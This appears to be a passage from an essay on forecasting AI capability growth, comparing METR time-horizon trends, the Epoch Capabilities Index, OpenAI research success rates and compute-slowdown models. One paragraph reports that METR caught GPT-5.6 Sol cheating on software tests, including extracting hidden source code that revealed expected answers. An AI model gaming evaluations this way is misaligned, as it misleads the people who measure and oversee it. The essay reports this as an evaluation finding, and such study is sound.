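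In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 does not. With fully corrected data, the forecasts in the table would be up to 20% lower and fall further short.

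Many of the remaining uncertainties also suggest that recent horizons are too high. People took very different amounts of time to complete the same task, and researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates. By one very uncertain calculation, removing this noise would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

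Such errors matter more for a short window, but they can't explain most of the speed-up. Two years contain 8.2 doublings at the 89-day rate and 3.7 at the 196.5-day rate. For measurement error alone to explain the difference, METR would have to have overestimated the latest models' horizons by a factor of 22 relative to those of models two years earlier. Correcting a 30% overestimate at the end of the window would only lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 95. Errors in the estimated length of the long tasks could have a larger effect. In METR's note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors passes on a colleague's warning that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. But when METR capped all tasks at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

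The model a forecast starts from also affects which rate looks best. The doubling time was 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, 62 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and 104 days over the whole period. A forecaster who started from GPT-5 would have predicted 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6 at the 131-day rate, which is too low, and 14.8 hours at the 89-day rate, which is too high by a similar factor.

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the result for Mythos Preview is only a rough lower bound.

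METR (2026) estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores the model's attempts to cheat. It found more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR trusts neither estimate. The lower one matches the slowest forecast, and the higher one is almost ten times the fastest.

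METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart in November 2026, with far longer tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their account of the work *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The longer tasks let the chart measure longer time horizons, but they also change the measure again. The previous change of tasks altered the growth rate without any change in the models.

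### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a partly separate test because it doesn't use human working times. Epoch AI dates a break in the index's growth to April 2024. With data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since then, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Later models support the faster rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Starting from GPT-5's score, growth of 15 points a year would give 166, and 8 points a year would give 159. Most of this period came after the data Epoch AI used, so the result doesn't depend much on how Epoch AI chose the break date.

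The rate also depends fairly little on the exact window. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year uses data from September 2024, five months after the break, to September 2026. Over five years, the two rates give scores that differ by 5 points.

If 5 index points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, growth of 14 to 15 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 122 to 130 days. That is close to METR's rate since 2023 but much slower than its rate since 2024. The earlier growth of 8 points a year is equivalent to a doubling every 228 days. The conversion may have changed since the index launched, and the two measures cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

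A second break may have followed in late 2025. METR had access to unreleased models and internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the index. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

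The best public scores don't show such a break. If the index had risen by 15 points a year until October 2025 and 1.9 times as fast afterwards, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 179. Even if it had risen only 1.5 times as fast, the score would have been 173, well above Astra's 166. But METR's figure covers one developer, whose models may have improved faster than the best score across all developers.

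Including unreleased models also affects the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the growth rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. The window since October 2025 is only a year long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check whether the faster rate will continue.

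### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on everyday research work instead of a fixed set of tests. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a logistic curve of the kind METR uses to the two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. These horizons are much shorter than METR's, but their growth rate is between METR's rates since 2019 and since 2023.

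The same curves give a different growth rate for the 80% horizon, which rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a long extrapolation from two groups of tasks, but it agrees with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Seven months is a very short window, and the mix of tasks that researchers give to agents may have changed during it. Still, the figures suggest that a rate fitted to METR's 50% horizon might not apply to work that requires high reliability.

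### Straight lines and curves

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on METR's data and puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, or growth of 6x to 8x a year. This is close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* uses a faster rate, which it attributes to developers rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. That share can't keep growing as quickly once it is large, so the post predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

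In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to using the data for such forecasts at all. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people whose working times define the scale are a small, biased sample. These problems change the level of the trend but not its growth rate if they affect all models equally. If newer models gain more on artificial tasks than on real ones, the estimated growth rate is also too high.

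The AI Futures Project also allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that an AI system able to do any task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. If the next doubling takes *D* days and each later one takes a fraction *g* of the time of the one before, *n* doublings take

$$D\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}$$

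With *D* = 131 and *g* = 0.9, five doublings take 536 days, only four months less than at a constant rate. The difference is larger over the 15.5 doublings needed to get from Opus 4.5's horizon to one of 125 working years. These would take 5.6 years at the constant rate. With shrinking doubling times, they would take 2.9 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 3.6 years. According to METR's note, the AI Futures Project's parameter for this effect can move its forecast for a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for setting the parameter.

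Jonas Moss tested whether METR's data could settle the shape of the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, he fitted all the models and tasks together and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. They described the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly:

| Shape | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
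|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | – | Almost never |

Moss's straight-line fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. His model measures horizons differently from METR's, so the gaps between the rows' dates are more informative than the dates themselves. The dates from the straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for a one-month horizon and by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. Moss says his intervals are too narrow because he had to treat the human working times as exact.

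Moss's main analysis used only the new release, which starts in 2023. A METR researcher replied that most of the curves, apart from the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law, would probably fit the data since 2019 poorly. Moss then added the earlier models and found that the four shapes still fit about equally well. None of them fit a visible bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, so he doubts that the older data are useful for forecasting. He didn't fit a line with a kink, so his comparison doesn't show whether growth changed once or is still accelerating. A short window makes this question harder to answer, because a gentle curve and a straight line look alike over two or three years.

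### Growth tied to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that even the long-run rate may be too fast. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves as developers spend more compute on experiments. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, this makes their log growth rates proportional:

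$$\text{future horizon growth}=\frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}\times\text{future compute growth}$$

If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, which would halve the growth rate on a log scale, a doubling time of 196.5 days would become 393 days.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes that used the same training methods, from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. As predicted, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families. Growth levelled off somewhat among the largest models, possibly because they had too little training text for their size. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

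In a forecast based on OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than under simple extrapolation. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth happens after the slowdown begins.

The fitting window therefore affects how much a slowdown matters. At the 131-day or 89-day rate, extrapolation from Opus 4.5 reaches a one-month horizon before 2028, so a slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone. A forecaster who uses the long-run rate, or who is predicting longer horizons or higher reliability, would have to account for the slowdown.

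The model assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without extra compute. METR's findings at Anthropic count against this assumption, since progress sped up there without faster growth in training compute. The model also starts from a constant growth rate for the horizon. If horizon growth sped up in 2024, its ratio to compute growth rose, because training compute was growing no faster than before. A compute slowdown could still slow capability growth, but the data since 2018 would no longer show by how much.

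### Do the recent years justify their own window?

Fitting only the recent years is justified if growth has changed, the new rate will last, and the window is long enough to measure it. For AI capability, the evidence for a change is fairly good. On METR's figures, the time horizon doubled every 256 days on average from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and every 116 days from then to Opus 4.5. If typical yearly shocks are 0.6 on the log scale, as in the earlier examples, these rates differ by 2.4 standard errors.

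The growth rates before and after the split differ by more than two standard errors. That would be significant if the date had been fixed beforehand, but a search for the best date raises the threshold to about 2.9. Splitting at November 2023 also makes the change look large, because that month's GPT-4 scored hardly better than the one from March. On the other hand, recent years alone should give the better forecast once the difference exceeds one standard error. The ECI's growth rate also changed in April 2024 and has stayed at its new level, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

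It is much less clear whether the new rate will last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers' efforts to train models to act over many steps could explain the faster growth since 2024, and warned that this might be a one-time gain from easy improvements. They thought it more likely that such training would keep growth above its earlier rate, and that automated research would speed it up further while limits on compute would slow it. On the ECI, the faster growth continued until at least September 2026, so it was not a very brief burst.

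The window since 2024 is too short to measure METR's growth rate well. In 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and the original set contained only 14 tasks of that length, according to *How to game the METR plot*. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that the data are too noisy to show it over shorter periods. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the essay considers Sonnet obviously more capable. Changing the tasks alone moved the 2024 rate from 10x to 17x a year, which compounds to a difference of about a factor of five over three years.

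Averaging over windows avoids choosing a date for the break. The three slopes on the new tasks average 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 125 days (7.6x a year). This is close to Moss's straight line and to the rate implied by the ECI since 2024. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at this rate gives a one-month horizon in August 2027. That forecast covers 1.7 years and is based on about two years of faster growth, a horizon ratio of 1.2. To reach a horizon of 125 working years, the same rate has to last 5.3 years, and the ratio falls to 0.4. The result then depends much more on whether growth keeps its present rate, accelerates or slows with compute.
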